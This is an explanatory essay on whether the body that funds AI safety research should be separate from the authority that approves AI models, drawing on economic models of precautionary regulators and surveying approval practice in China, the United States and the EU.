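# Separating AI safety research funding from the approval of AI models

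## Who pays for the evidence, who judges it and who decides

Separating research funding from approval would divide the regulation of risky products, including artificial intelligence (AI) models, between two public bodies with different mandates. One would decide whether a product may go on sale, and the other would decide how much to spend on studying its risks. The case for this separation comes from economic models in which a regulator told to be cautious funds too little research, and then rejects safe products or permits harmful ones. Governments have tried parts of the arrangement with food, pesticides and industrial chemicals, and a few now run public bodies that test AI models.

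Suppose a company has trained a language model that finds and repairs faults in software, and wants to sell access to it. The same skill could help intruders break into the computer systems of a hospital or a water utility. The law forbids the company from releasing the model until a public authority permits it.

Someone first has to fund research, which means deciding how much to spend on studying an AI model's risks and which studies to pay for. These are mostly model evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Someone then has to make a risk assessment, judging from the available studies how likely and how severe a harm is. The last task is approval, which is part of risk management, or deciding what to do about a risk after it has been assessed. The decision can be to permit the model, refuse it, or permit it with conditions such as checks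 on who the customers are.

Paying for the evidence, judging it and deciding on release can each fall to the company, the authority or a third body. The company can set its own test budget, write its own safety report and, where the law allows it, release the model on its own judgement. The authority can instead control the research money, employ the scientists who read the results and issue the permit. Third bodies that can take on some of this work include a research institute with its own grants, a scientific agency that gives opinions but cannot refuse approval, and a minister who decides after the authority has advised.

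It is normal for a system to separate some of these roles and combine others. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles new drugs. The developer pays for and runs the trials, first on animals and then on people, and submits a massive dossier. The FDA assesses the dossier and decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA also influences research funding, because by requiring certain trials it sets a minimum for the developer's research budget, although it contributes no money itself.

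### Two errors, and what a study is worth

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or release a product until a public authority, the approver, permits it. The approver can err by permitting a product that does more harm than good (a false approval) or by refusing one that would have done more good than harm (a false rejection). Both terms refer to the product's actual effects, so an approver can make either error even when it reasons well from the evidence it has.

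How an approver balances false approvals against false rejections depends on its mandate. An approver with a cost-benefit mandate weighs expected benefits against expected harms, while one with a precautionary mandate gives extra weight to possible harm when the evidence is uncertain. The precautionary approver therefore accepts more false rejections to avoid some false approvals.

Research can reduce both errors, but only if the approver acts on it. In an invented example, releasing the software model brings $100 million in net benefit if it is safe and does $400 million in net harm if it is dangerous, while refusing it brings nothing either way. Before any study, the approver puts the chance of danger at 10%. The expected net benefit of release is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or $50 million, so an approver with a cost-benefit mandate permits it. The approver would permit release at any chance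 of danger below 100/(100 + 400), which is 20%.

A laboratory now offers a study that raises an alarm 60% of the time if the model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, an alarm raises the chance of danger to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.27), about 18%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.63), about 6%. Both figures are below 20%, so the approver permits the model whatever the laboratory reports.

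The value of information is the expected gain from the chance that a study's result will change the decision. Here no result would change it, so the study is worth nothing, even if the laboratory does it for free.

Suppose instead that a more accurate study catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so the approver refuses it. Alarms occur in 18% of cases, and each refusal avoids an expected loss of $150 million, so the study is worth $27 million before costs.

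The approver's mandate matters as much as the laboratory's skill. For example, the same weak study might go to an approver with a precautionary mandate, who counts every dollar of harm five times.

| What the approver knows | Chance of danger | Expected value of release, harm counted once | Expected value of release, harm counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 10% | +$50 million | −$110 million |
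| Alarm | 18% | +$9 million | −$282 million |
| Clean result | 6% | +$70 million | −$25 million |

Whatever the weak study finds, the cost-benefit approver permits the model and the precautionary approver refuses it, so the study is useful to neither. If the precautionary approver multiplied harm by three instead of five, a clean result would lead it to permit the model, and the same study would be worth paying for.

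This example depends on the 10% assumed at the start. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can supply such a figure for the most advanced AI models. They list "Knightian uncertainty", where people cannot assign probabilities to the harms at all, among the obstacles to approval regulation. Without that figure, the calculation cannot be done, though a study that cannot change the decision is still useless.

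Research improves approval decisions if it reduces the losses from false approvals and false rejections by more than the cost of the research and the delay. Delay can remove most of the gain from testing. With the sharper study, testing first is worth $77 million, compared with $50 million for immediate release. But suppose the model has a commercial life of two years, with benefits and harms spread evenly over it, and the study takes six months. The delay then removes a quarter of the $77 million, leaving about $58 million. The advantage of testing falls from $27 million to under $8 million, before subtracting the laboratory's fee.

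### Separate from whom?

People who call for "independent" evidence may have any of several arrangements in mind.

Funding separation means the research funder and the approver are different bodies with different mandates. In a hypothetical case, a public institute would choose the tests for an AI model and pay for them from a budget the approver does not control. The approver's staff might still read the results and decide whether to approve the model.

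Assessment separation means that one body assesses risk and another manages it, whoever pays for the studies. For example, a scientific panel would judge how dangerous a model is, and a ministry would decide whether it may go on sale. The panel might have no money to commission tests.

A tester is independent of the developer if the people who run the evaluation do not work for the company whose model they evaluate. This is a narrower condition than either kind of separation, and it can be met without them. At a meeting with the White House on 3 December 2026, the companies behind a voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor is a separate firm, even though the developer hires it.

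Developer-paid testing does not count as funding separation, even though the developer and the approver are different bodies, because the developer has a stake in the product and no public mandate. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would, which gives the firm reason to test more. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter wrote that whether the extra testing is a good thing depends partly on how far the results are a public good, meaning something that others can use without paying for it. This matters for the choice of funder because, if the whole industry can learn from one company's tests how such models fail, the company captures only part of their value and will tend to pay for too few.

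These arrangements address different failures. A separate funder can change how much research gets done and on what. A separate assessor makes it harder for officials to interpret the evidence to favour the decision they already prefer. With an outside tester, the developer no longer does the measurement itself. One arrangement can't substitute for another, so the weak study in the example would have been just as useless if an impartial assessor had read it.

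Most of the historical cases separate only some of the tasks. The European Union's food assessor does not make the final decision, but it has no research budget. In the American dispute over the plastics chemical bisphenol A, one agency paid for research and another used it. Pesticide makers pay for the studies that regulators use to judge their products. A good or bad record in any of these cases is therefore only partial evidence about fully separating research funding from approval.

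### Approval before release for AI models

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for frontier AI, the most generally capable models, that draws on American aircraft certification. Before starting a training run above a large threshold of computing power, a developer would need authorisation and would have to supply a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After the experiments and a check of the results, the regulator would issue a permit with conditions on deployment. The developer would therefore design the tests, while the regulator would judge them and decide on approval, with no separate funder.

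*Certified Safe* acknowledges difficulties, including writing a complete list of requirements, devising reliable experiments for each, and stopping a company from using an unapproved model internally. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. In their account, drug approval works because the product is a definable molecule, the firms are known, outsiders can see that testing is taking place, and regulators know where to look for most of the harm. A frontier model is harder to define as a product, and many actors are involved in building and adapting it.

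As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union legally requires companies to get a public authority's approval before releasing a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that the public cannot access. Companies must file before they make such a service public, as the Global Times explained in *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. The assessment and registration duties apply to systems able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which put the number of nationally registered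 services at 1,245. Mondaq's legal commentary *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") reports that failure to file was among the first targets of a national enforcement campaign begun in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* treats it as an open question whether the system is mere registration or licensing in practice, and notes that two leading scholars disagree. The rules also require services to uphold "socialist core values", so a good part of the authorities' review concerns speech.

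In the United States, the government has restricted access to AI models in practice, although its formal scheme for early access is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. About ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive formally barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing regime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told staff that the government would approve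 early access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cited The Information.

A White House official denied giving approvals for private releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the practice a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The government finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had still not published it by mid-October.

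Bills in Congress would write approval of AI models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. A separate House bill would require review by the National Security Agency, but *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk) reports that the developer could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. None of these bills is law. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk uses of AI, though these duties do not yet apply. For general-purpose models, it requires evaluation and reporting but not a permit.

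### Why the errors are hard to count

A harmful product on the market leaves evidence of its harm. In 1937 an American company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that doctors were reporting deaths within about a month and that more than 100 people died. Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs the following year.

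An approver's record shows some of its false approvals but almost none of its false rejections, because nobody sees the effects of a refused product unless another country approves it. The FDA refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, and birth defects abroad later showed that it had been right. Good results abroad could likewise reveal a false rejection.

AI models offer less of this kind of comparison. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the American action against Anthropic lasted nineteen days. It took the models away from all customers at once, so no country kept them to serve as a comparison. The shutdown may have prevented a serious attack, or it may only have deprived hospitals and banks of three weeks of help in repairing their software. China's published totals have a similar gap because they count only the services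 that completed registration, not those that withdrew or failed.

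## Why a cautious regulator may commission too little research

A regulator told to be cautious may commission less research than one told to weigh costs and benefits, though most people would expect it to commission more. *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth, 2015) tested this expectation with an economic model in which a single regulator pays for the research and then decides on the product, and found that the expectation often fails. The cautious regulator may buy a weaker study and so permit more harmful products.

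### Deciding by the worst plausible odds

Heyen and colleagues model precaution as a way of deciding when nobody knows the chance of harm, a condition economists call ambiguity. The precautionary approver in the software example, by contrast, had an estimate of the chance of danger and gave harm several times its normal weight. In their model, a regulator with a cost-benefit mandate still settles on a single probability, usually 50% when there is no data in either direction. A regulator with a precautionary mandate keeps a range of probabilities, which runs from 37.5% to 62.5% in the paper's numerical examples.

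To decide with a range, the precautionary regulator uses maxmin expected utility, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989. It works out the expected result of each option at every probability in the range and notes the worst. Then it picks the option whose worst expected result is highest. If q is the chance of harm, it chooses the option that maximises

min over q of [(1 − q) × payoff if safe + q × payoff if harmful].

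If the range shrinks to a single figure, this becomes ordinary expected value, so the cost-benefit mandate is a special case of the rule.

The regulator first chooses how precise a study to buy. The result can be correct, wrong or inconclusive, and greater precision makes wrong and inconclusive results less likely. After seeing the result, the regulator updates every probability in its range by Bayes' rule and decides what to do about the product. The precautionary regulator applies maxmin to both decisions.

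The paper works through two cases. One comes from the European outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain in 2011, which killed 53 people. Officials issued alerts that effectively forced Spanish cucumbers off the market, but further research pointed to bean sprouts from a German farm. In the simplified version, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must ban either cucumbers or sprouts. The right ban is worth €500 million and the wrong one loses €500 million. (The real EFSA only advises, so the model gives it a power it lacks.)

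In the other case, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must decide whether to approve a new pesticide. Approval gains $500 million if the pesticide is harmless and loses $500 million if it is harmful, while refusal gains and loses nothing. The table shows the benefit each kind of regulator expects from a study, minus the study's cost, in millions of euros for the food ban and millions of dollars for the pesticide.

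| Precision of study | Cost | Food ban, cost-benefit | Food ban, precautionary | Pesticide, cost-benefit | Pesticide, precautionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 261 | 197 | 103 | 48 |
| Medium | 110 | 322 | 295 | 106 | 46 |
| High | 165 | 310 | 299 | 73 | 11 |

The cost-benefit regulator commissions the medium study in both cases. The precautionary regulator chooses the high study for the food ban, as most people would expect, but the low study for the pesticide. The margins in the pesticide case are only $3 million and $2 million, and the numbers are invented. However, the paper also proves algebraically that widening the range in the pesticide case always reduces the benefit of extra precision, provided that a clear result still settles the decision.

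### Precautionary Learning and Research Pessimism

Heyen and colleagues trace the difference to two opposing effects. "Precautionary Learning" makes research more attractive to a cautious regulator because a precise study does more to improve its worst case. By the paper's formulas, if the low-precision study finds no harm from the pesticide, the cost-benefit regulator puts the chance that it is harmless at 86%, while the precautionary regulator's worst-case figure is 79%. If the medium-precision study finds no harm, the figures are 95% and 92%. The more precise study therefore adds 9 percentage points for the cost-benefit regulator and nearly 14 for the precautionary one.

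"Research Pessimism" reduces the demand for research when a regulator is deciding whether to buy it. A study of the pesticide is useful only if it comes back clean, because any other result leads to refusal, which is worth nothing. The cost-benefit regulator expects a clean result from the low-precision study 44% of the time. The precautionary regulator assumes a 62.5% chance of harm, so it expects one only 36% of the time. It therefore has less reason to pay for the study, which will probably lead it to refuse, as it would have done anyway.

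Research Pessimism disappears in the food case because correctly identifying the sprouts is worth €500 million, the same as correctly identifying the cucumbers. In the pesticide case, a correct approval is worth $500 million and a correct refusal is worth nothing. As this gap in value between the two correct decisions grows, the net effect of precaution on research falls. The effect turns negative before the gap reaches the cost of a wrong decision, and stays at the same negative level once the gap exceeds that cost. Approval of a new product usually resembles the pesticide case, as it did for the software model in the earlier example, because refusal leaves things as they were.

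Precautionary Learning is also less robust than Research Pessimism. The proof covers only narrow ranges of probability, and with wide ranges the effect can reverse, while Research Pessimism persists. In the food case, Precautionary Learning also depends on the regulator's worst case changing with the result. If the study points to sprouts, the worst case is that cucumbers were the likelier culprit before the study, and vice versa. A regulator that had to choose one worst-case probability at the start and keep it would value every study of the vegetables exactly as the cost-benefit regulator does.

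*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) studies a maxmin decision-maker who can keep gathering evidence for as long as it likes. It tends to search for too long when uncertainty is modest, but it may stop too early when uncertainty is high, because it foresees that its later self would not know when to stop. Knowing that a cautious body follows maxmin is therefore not enough to tell whether it will learn too much or too little.

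### When a weaker study lets more harm through

In the pesticide case, the low-precision study wrongly clears 12% of harmful pesticides, compared with under 5% for the medium-precision study. It also fails to clear 25% of harmless ones, compared with 9%. Because the precautionary regulator buys the cheaper study, it makes more false approvals and more false rejections than the cost-benefit regulator. Even if the cost-benefit regulator permitted the pesticide after every inconclusive result, it would approve 9% of the harmful ones, which is still less than 12%.

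A cautious regulator makes more false approvals only if it still trusts a weak study that finds no harm. When the paper's calculation is repeated for other ranges, the precautionary regulator buys the medium study, as the cost-benefit regulator does, if the highest plausible chance of harm is below about 58%. Between about 58% and 73%, it buys the low-precision study and approves harmful pesticides more often. Above 73%, no study is worth its price, so a regulator free to buy none rejects every pesticide. This prevents all false approvals but also keeps out every harmless product.

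Research Pessimism therefore leads to false rejections more reliably than to false approvals. *Certified Safe* and other proposals for AI approval aim mainly to stop dangerous releases, and a regulator that rejected every model would do that with no research budget.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) finds a similar cut-off in a model of bets on coloured balls. The decision-maker samples for longer as ambiguity grows, but once ambiguity reaches a certain level, it is best not to sample at all.

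Heyen and colleagues suggest that having separate institutions make the research and regulatory decisions might reconcile precaution with better-informed regulation. However, they do not model a second institution, and they leave the design of such institutions to later work on real cases.

### Why the starting point matters

In the pesticide case, a precautionary regulator behaves exactly like an ordinary one who believes the chance of harm is 62.5% instead of 50%. Auster and colleagues point out that maxmin has distinctive effects only when the better state of the world depends on the action taken. Here it doesn't, because a harmful pesticide is never better than a harmless one, whatever the regulator does. In such cases, the maxmin decision-maker behaves like an ordinary one who believes the most pessimistic probability in the range.

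An example separate from the paper's own shows how such pessimism affects the value of research. In it, approving a product is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and refusing it is worth 0. If q is the probability of harm, the expected value of approval is 10 − 40q, so the regulator breaks even at a 25% chance of harm. A perfect study reveals whether the product is harmful. The cost-benefit regulator uses the midpoint of each range of q, while the maxmin regulator compares its worst-case results with and without the study.

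| Plausible chance of harm | Cost-benefit decision without a study | Value of a perfect study to it | Maxmin decision without a study | Value of a perfect study to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Permit | 3.75 | Permit | 6 |
| 15% to 35% | Indifferent | 7.5 | Refuse | 6.5 |
| 30% to 70% | Refuse | 5 | Refuse | 3 |

When the probability that the product is safe ranges from 30% to 70%, both regulators would refuse approval without a study, so a study helps only if it shows that the product is safe. That result brings 10. The regulator that uses the midpoint gives it a 50% chance and values the study at 5. The maxmin regulator gives it only a 30% chance and values the study at 3, which is the simplest case of Research Pessimism.

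When the range is 5% to 20%, both regulators would permit the product, and a study helps by preventing a loss of 30. The regulator that uses the midpoint sees a 12.5% chance of preventing that loss, so it values the study at 3.75. The one that uses the worst case sees a 20% chance and values it at 6. Precaution now raises the value of the study because the pessimistic regulator thinks a mistake is more likely.

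Heyen and colleagues assume that both kinds of error cause equal losses, whereas in this illustration a false approval causes three times the loss of a false rejection. They also assume that the cost-benefit regulator starts exactly at break-even. Here, that is true only in the row for the range of 15% to 35%, where precaution lowers the value of the study, as it does for the pesticide in their example.

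*Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (Stephenson 2007) models how an agency's initial view of a new rule, such as a ban on asbestos, affects how much research it buys before deciding whether to adopt it. The rule has an unknown net benefit b, with expected value μ, and adopting it costs the agency k in paperwork and procedure. The agency can pay for research that reveals b with some probability. Under Proposition 1, the agency buys less research the further apart μ and k are, and the most when they are equal, which is when an uninformed agency is indifferent between adopting the rule and leaving things alone.

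The value of research rises with k until k reaches μ, then falls. When μ is above k, the agency would adopt the rule without research, so it gains from research only if b turns out to be below k. Raising k makes that more likely and the saving larger. When μ is below k, the agency would not adopt the rule without research, so research helps only if b turns out to be above k, which becomes less likely as k rises.

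In the illustration, the same peak occurs when the chance of harm, q, is 25%, where a perfect study is worth 7.5. The study is worth 30q below that point and 10(1 − q) above it. Precaution works like an increase in q. It makes research more valuable to a regulator that would otherwise permit the product, unless the increase goes well past break-even, but less valuable to one that would already refuse.

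The pesticide result of Heyen and colleagues therefore depends heavily on its starting point. They begin with a cost-benefit regulator at the peak, where research is worth most to it, so either pessimism or optimism can only reduce its interest in research. Whether precaution "often" leaves regulators less informed depends on how often they start near break-even or already inclined to refuse. In the software example, approval looked worthwhile at the start, and counting harm three times made the weak study worth buying.

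Stephenson also shows, in Proposition 3, that an agency with more than two options has the greatest incentive to learn when all of them look equally good to it while it is uninformed. An approver of AI models might be able to permit a model for vetted customers only. If that option looks clearly better than the others before any testing, the approver has less reason to test. Stephenson cites a 2005 result by Szalay that, under certain conditions, an agent investigates more when its intermediate options are taken away.

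His paper gives another reason to expect too little research, which applies even when the agency isn't cautious. Research takes staff, money and time from an agency's other work, and the agency feels that loss more than the legislature or court overseeing it. An overseer with the same policy views would therefore still want more research than the agency does. One remedy is to make the agency's default choice more burdensome. If an approver is inclined to refuse, the law could require it to justify each refusal in detail and in writing. This would bring it closer to indifference between approving and refusing, and so give it more reason to investigate, while leaving research and approval in the same body.

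### A regulator that ignores profits

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) gives a different explanation for underinvestment. The paper's regulator knows how likely each level of harm is, but it is biased because it counts the benefits and harms to consumers and leaves out the firm's profit.

Let V be the benefit to consumers, π the firm's profit and S = V + π the total surplus before subtracting the harm h. Research reveals h with probability r, at a cost c(r) that rises increasingly steeply. A planner who counts all of these would permit a product if its known harm is below S. If research does not reveal the harm, the planner would permit the product if its expected harm, E[h], is at most S.

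Lemma 1 gives the planner's best level of research, r\*. The planner keeps buying research until the cost of a little more, c′(r\*), equals the expected gain from learning h:

- If E[h] ≤ S, the gain is the average of h − S over all possible harms, counting zero wherever h is below S.
- If E[h] > S, the gain is the average of S − h, counting zero wherever h is above S.

The split arises because the planner's default decision depends on expected harm. When expected harm is modest, the planner would permit the product without further research, so research helps by revealing unexpectedly large harm. When expected harm is large, the planner would ban the product, so research helps by showing that the harm is small enough to accept. The gain from research is largest when expected harm equals total surplus, which is Stephenson's indifference point in another setting.

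The regulator makes the same calculation with profit missing. It can impose a fine L(h) on a product with proven harm, and it counts the fine as a benefit to consumers. Permitting such a product is therefore worth V + L(h) − h to the regulator, which falls short of the planner's S − h by π − L(h). Suppose the regulator makes the same final decisions as the planner. If expected harm exceeds total surplus, its level of research r̂ satisfies

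c′(r̂) = c′(r\*) − ∫₀^S (π − L(h)) dG(h),

where G is the probability distribution of harm. The subtracted term is the profit, net of fines, that firms would earn on products that research showed to be acceptable. The regulator does not count that money, so it investigates too little unless fines take the whole profit.

If expected harm does not exceed total surplus, the sign changes:

c′(r̂) = c′(r\*) + ∫₀^S L(h) dG(h) + π(1 − G(S)).

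Research now lets the regulator collect fines that it could not impose without proof of harm. Research also leads to bans on products with h above S, and the regulator ignores the profit lost to those bans. Both effects lead the regulator to do too much research.

Proposition 6 sets out the rules that would correct the regulator's decisions. In every case, the law must cap the regulator's research resources at the efficient level. If expected harm exceeds total surplus, S, the law must also let the regulator ban a product without proof of harm and must set fines equal to the whole profit. If expected harm lies between V and S, the law must forbid bans without proof, and fines must be large enough to stop the regulator from banning products with known harms in that interval. If expected harm is below V, neither the fines nor the power to ban without proof affects the final decision. A cap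 can only restrain research, so when the regulator investigates too little, the fines have to correct this. But Figueroa and colleagues also prove that these rules leave the firm with no reason to investigate harm itself.

To show the size of the bias, suppose the benefit of 10 in the earlier illustration consists of 6 for consumers and 4 in profit. A harmful product does 40 of harm, so its net value is still −30, and there are no fines. At a 50% chance of harm, expected harm is 20, twice the total benefit. A perfect study is then worth 5 to the planner but 3 to the regulator, because the regulator counts only the consumer benefit of 6 when a safe product reaches the market. At a 10% chance of harm, the study is worth 3 to the planner and 3.4 to the regulator.

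At a 20% chance of harm, whether the regulator investigates too much or too little depends on its legal powers. Expected harm is 8, which is less than the total surplus of 10 but more than the consumers' 6. If the law forbids bans without proof, a study is worth 6.8 to the regulator and 6 to the planner, so the regulator investigates too much, in line with Proposition 6. If the law allows such bans, the regulator would ban the product by default, and the study is worth 4.8 to it, so it investigates too little. Approval regulation gives an authority much the same power, because it can refuse a product that nobody has shown to be harmful. Underinvestment may therefore be more common under approval regulation than comparing expected harm with total surplus suggests.

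The regulator in this model acts only after the product has entered the market, whereas approval comes before. This difference matters less than it might because the model sets both profits and harms to zero while the regulator investigates, as they would be for a product awaiting approval. Fines are harder to apply to approval, but Figueroa and colleagues also interpret them as money the firm must spend on reducing harm, which resembles a condition on a permit.

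Some agencies may plausibly be biased towards consumers. Figueroa and colleagues note that the FDA's primary mandate is to protect public health. An agency that approves AI models might instead be instructed to promote the industry, and could then give profit too much weight. If so, it would undervalue research when it was inclined to approve a model.

### Whether real mandates resemble maxmin

None of these three papers measures how much any agency spends on research. Their results apply to real regulators only as far as their assumptions hold, starting with the assumption that maxmin represents precaution.

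Under European case law, the precautionary principle allows a regulator to act before the evidence is complete. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, reports that it covers situations where studies leave the existence or extent of a risk uncertain but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. Authorities may then restrict the product, provided the measures are objective and do not discriminate. This wording does not require an authority to use the worst plausible probability, or specify how much research to commission before acting. An agency could satisfy it by using maxmin, giving extra weight to harm, or doing an ordinary cost-benefit calculation with a pessimistic estimate.

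Different formal decision rules can lead to opposite conclusions about research. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) observes that public references to precaution are usually loose and qualitative, and derives precautionary choices from several rules. One is a version of minimax regret. In its basic form, this rule has the regulator choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best decision.

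Minimax regret is also a cautious decision rule, but it can lead a regulator to value research that has no value under maxmin. Consider the regulator in the 10 and −30 illustration, if it finds every probability of harm from 0 to 100% plausible. Under maxmin, it refuses the product and places no value on a perfect study, because in the worst case the product is certain to be harmful and the study would only confirm the refusal. Under minimax regret, it compares the losses from a wrong decision, which are 30 for permitting a harmful product and 10 for refusing a safe one. It again refuses, but a perfect study would remove the possible loss of 10, so it would pay up to 10 for the study. Heyen and colleagues expect other models of ambiguity aversion to produce effects like those in their paper, but they leave the comparison to future work and do not mention minimax regret.

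Maxmin answers part of Carpenter and Ezell's worry that nobody can assign probabilities to the harms of frontier AI, since it needs a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. But someone still has to choose the range, and in the model its width depends on the regulator's attitude to uncertainty and does not follow from data. In the pesticide case, raising the upper end from 55% to 65% would change which study the regulator buys. Two officials with the same evidence about an AI model could therefore disagree on the research budget without either making an error.

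The model also assumes that the regulator knows what harm to look for. Randall (2015), in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, distinguishes cases where people can list the outcomes but not their probabilities from cases where some outcomes are missing from the list. A regulator learns little about a danger nobody has thought to test for from a precise study of whether an AI model can break into computer systems. Research on unlisted harms is valuable partly because it finds new questions, and the calculations above leave out that value.

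A regulator may also commission little research because it has to act before the results are in. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that full information about an AI system may arrive only after intervention has become more costly or less effective. Regulators may then have to act on incomplete early evidence, and cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution. An authority that stopped testing early for this reason would look pessimistic, although it would be trying to avoid intervening too late.

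### Whether regulators choose and pay for the research

In the model by Heyen and colleagues, the regulator can commission research as precise as it likes but bears the full cost. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, it chooses the level of precision within a limit set by law. In Stephenson's model, the agency divides scarce resources between research and other activities. This is probably closest to how an ordinary public agency works, where the legislature sets the total budget and managers allocate it.

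If the agency's research budget is fixed, Research Pessimism would affect which products it studies more than how much it spends overall. A cautious agency would neglect products it already expected to refuse, because more research seems unlikely to change its mind. It would spend more on products it was inclined to permit but had some doubt about. A larger budget would not necessarily correct this, because the agency could spend the extra money the same way.

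The prediction of too little research also weakens when someone else pays. Randall quotes Viscusi and Zeckhauser's judgement that the FDA shows "a strong aversion to ambiguous risks". They think this is the wrong attitude, because patients can learn from an uncertain treatment and switch if it fails. Randall objects that most of this advantage comes from differences between patients, and argues that the public has good reasons to want a risk-averse safety regulator.

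If Viscusi and Zeckhauser are right about the FDA, it is close to the cautious regulator of the Heidelberg model. Yet it demands extensive trials, which the developer pays for. The pesticide figures show why a cautious regulator might do this. Before subtracting the cost of research, the precautionary regulator expects benefits of $103 million, $156 million and $176 million from studies of low, medium and high precision. If the applicant pays, both the precautionary and the cost-benefit regulator ask for the high-precision study. A regulator that does not pay for testing is more likely to demand too much of it.

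## What a separate research budget changes, and when it changes nothing

Giving the research budget to a separate body can correct how much evidence an approver has, but not the rule the approver uses to decide. A hypothetical product, based on the model by Figueroa and colleagues, illustrates the difference. The example adds a separate funder, which their paper does not include.

### One product, two research budgets

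Approving the product brings $2 million to consumers and $2 million in profit to the firm. The product does either no harm or $12 million of harm, with equal probability, and there are no fines. The approver counts the consumers' gain and the harm but not the profit. Without evidence, it refuses the product, because the expected harm of $6 million exceeds the consumers' gain. A study with probability r of revealing the level of harm costs 2r² million dollars, so a 50% chance of an answer costs $0.5 million and certainty costs $2 million.

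The approver gains from a study only if the product is harmless, because it would refuse the product in every other case. Approving a harmless product is worth 2 to the approver, and half of such products are harmless, so learning how harmful a product is is worth 1 on average. The approver chooses r to maximise r − 2r², which gives r = 0.25. A research funder that also counts the profit values a harmless product at 4, so it values learning the harm at 2. It maximises 2r − 2r² and chooses r = 0.5.

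| | Approver sets the research budget | Separate funder sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the harm | 25% | 50% |
| Harmless products approved | 25% | 50% |
| Harmful products approved | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of research ($ million) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Net welfare ($ million) | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The funder spends four times as much, and the extra $0.375 million buys $0.5 million in additional benefits. The approver has no reason to resist, because it also wants harmless products on the market and no longer pays for the research to find them.

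Now suppose the lower of the two possible harms is $3 million instead of zero. Approval is efficient when the harm is $3 million, because the total gain is $4 million. But the approver ignores profit and counts only the consumers' gain of $2 million, so it refuses. It also refuses if the harm is $12 million or if it learns nothing. If the approver counted profit, the best study would have r = 0.125 and would add about $0.03 million to welfare. With this approver, the same study would not change the decision and would only lose its cost, so a sensible funder buys no research.

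Many real products would fall between these two cases. Suppose a quarter of products cause no harm, a quarter cause a harm of 3 and half cause a harm of 12. A funder that expected efficient decisions would choose r = 0.31. A funder that knew how this approver decides would choose 0.25, because discovering a harm of 3 would bring it no benefit. If the approver set r itself, it would choose 0.125. Separation therefore still helps, but it achieves only part of the potential gain.

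Taking the research budget away from a precautionary approver likewise works only if the approver responds to the results. In Heyen and colleagues' pesticide example, moving the budget to a funder with a cost-benefit mandate removes Research Pessimism. The funder buys the medium-precision study, and the approver permits the pesticide after a clean result. The approver then permits fewer harmful pesticides than it would with its own cheaper study.

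The effect is larger for an approver so cautious that it would buy no study and refuse every pesticide. If it got the medium study free, it would approve about nine in ten harmless pesticides, as long as its highest plausible chance of harm before the study was below about 95%. Above 95%, it would still refuse every pesticide, because even after a clean result its highest plausible chance of harm would be more than half.

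### What separation needs to succeed

The funder must have a better mandate than the approver, which sometimes means doing less research. If the product above had a 60% chance of doing no harm and a 40% chance of doing $3 million of harm, its total gain of $4 million would exceed the harm either way, so no study would be needed. An approver that didn't count profit would permit the product without evidence, since the expected harm is only $1.2 million, but it would still pay for research to find the more harmful products and ban them. A funder that counted profit would not.

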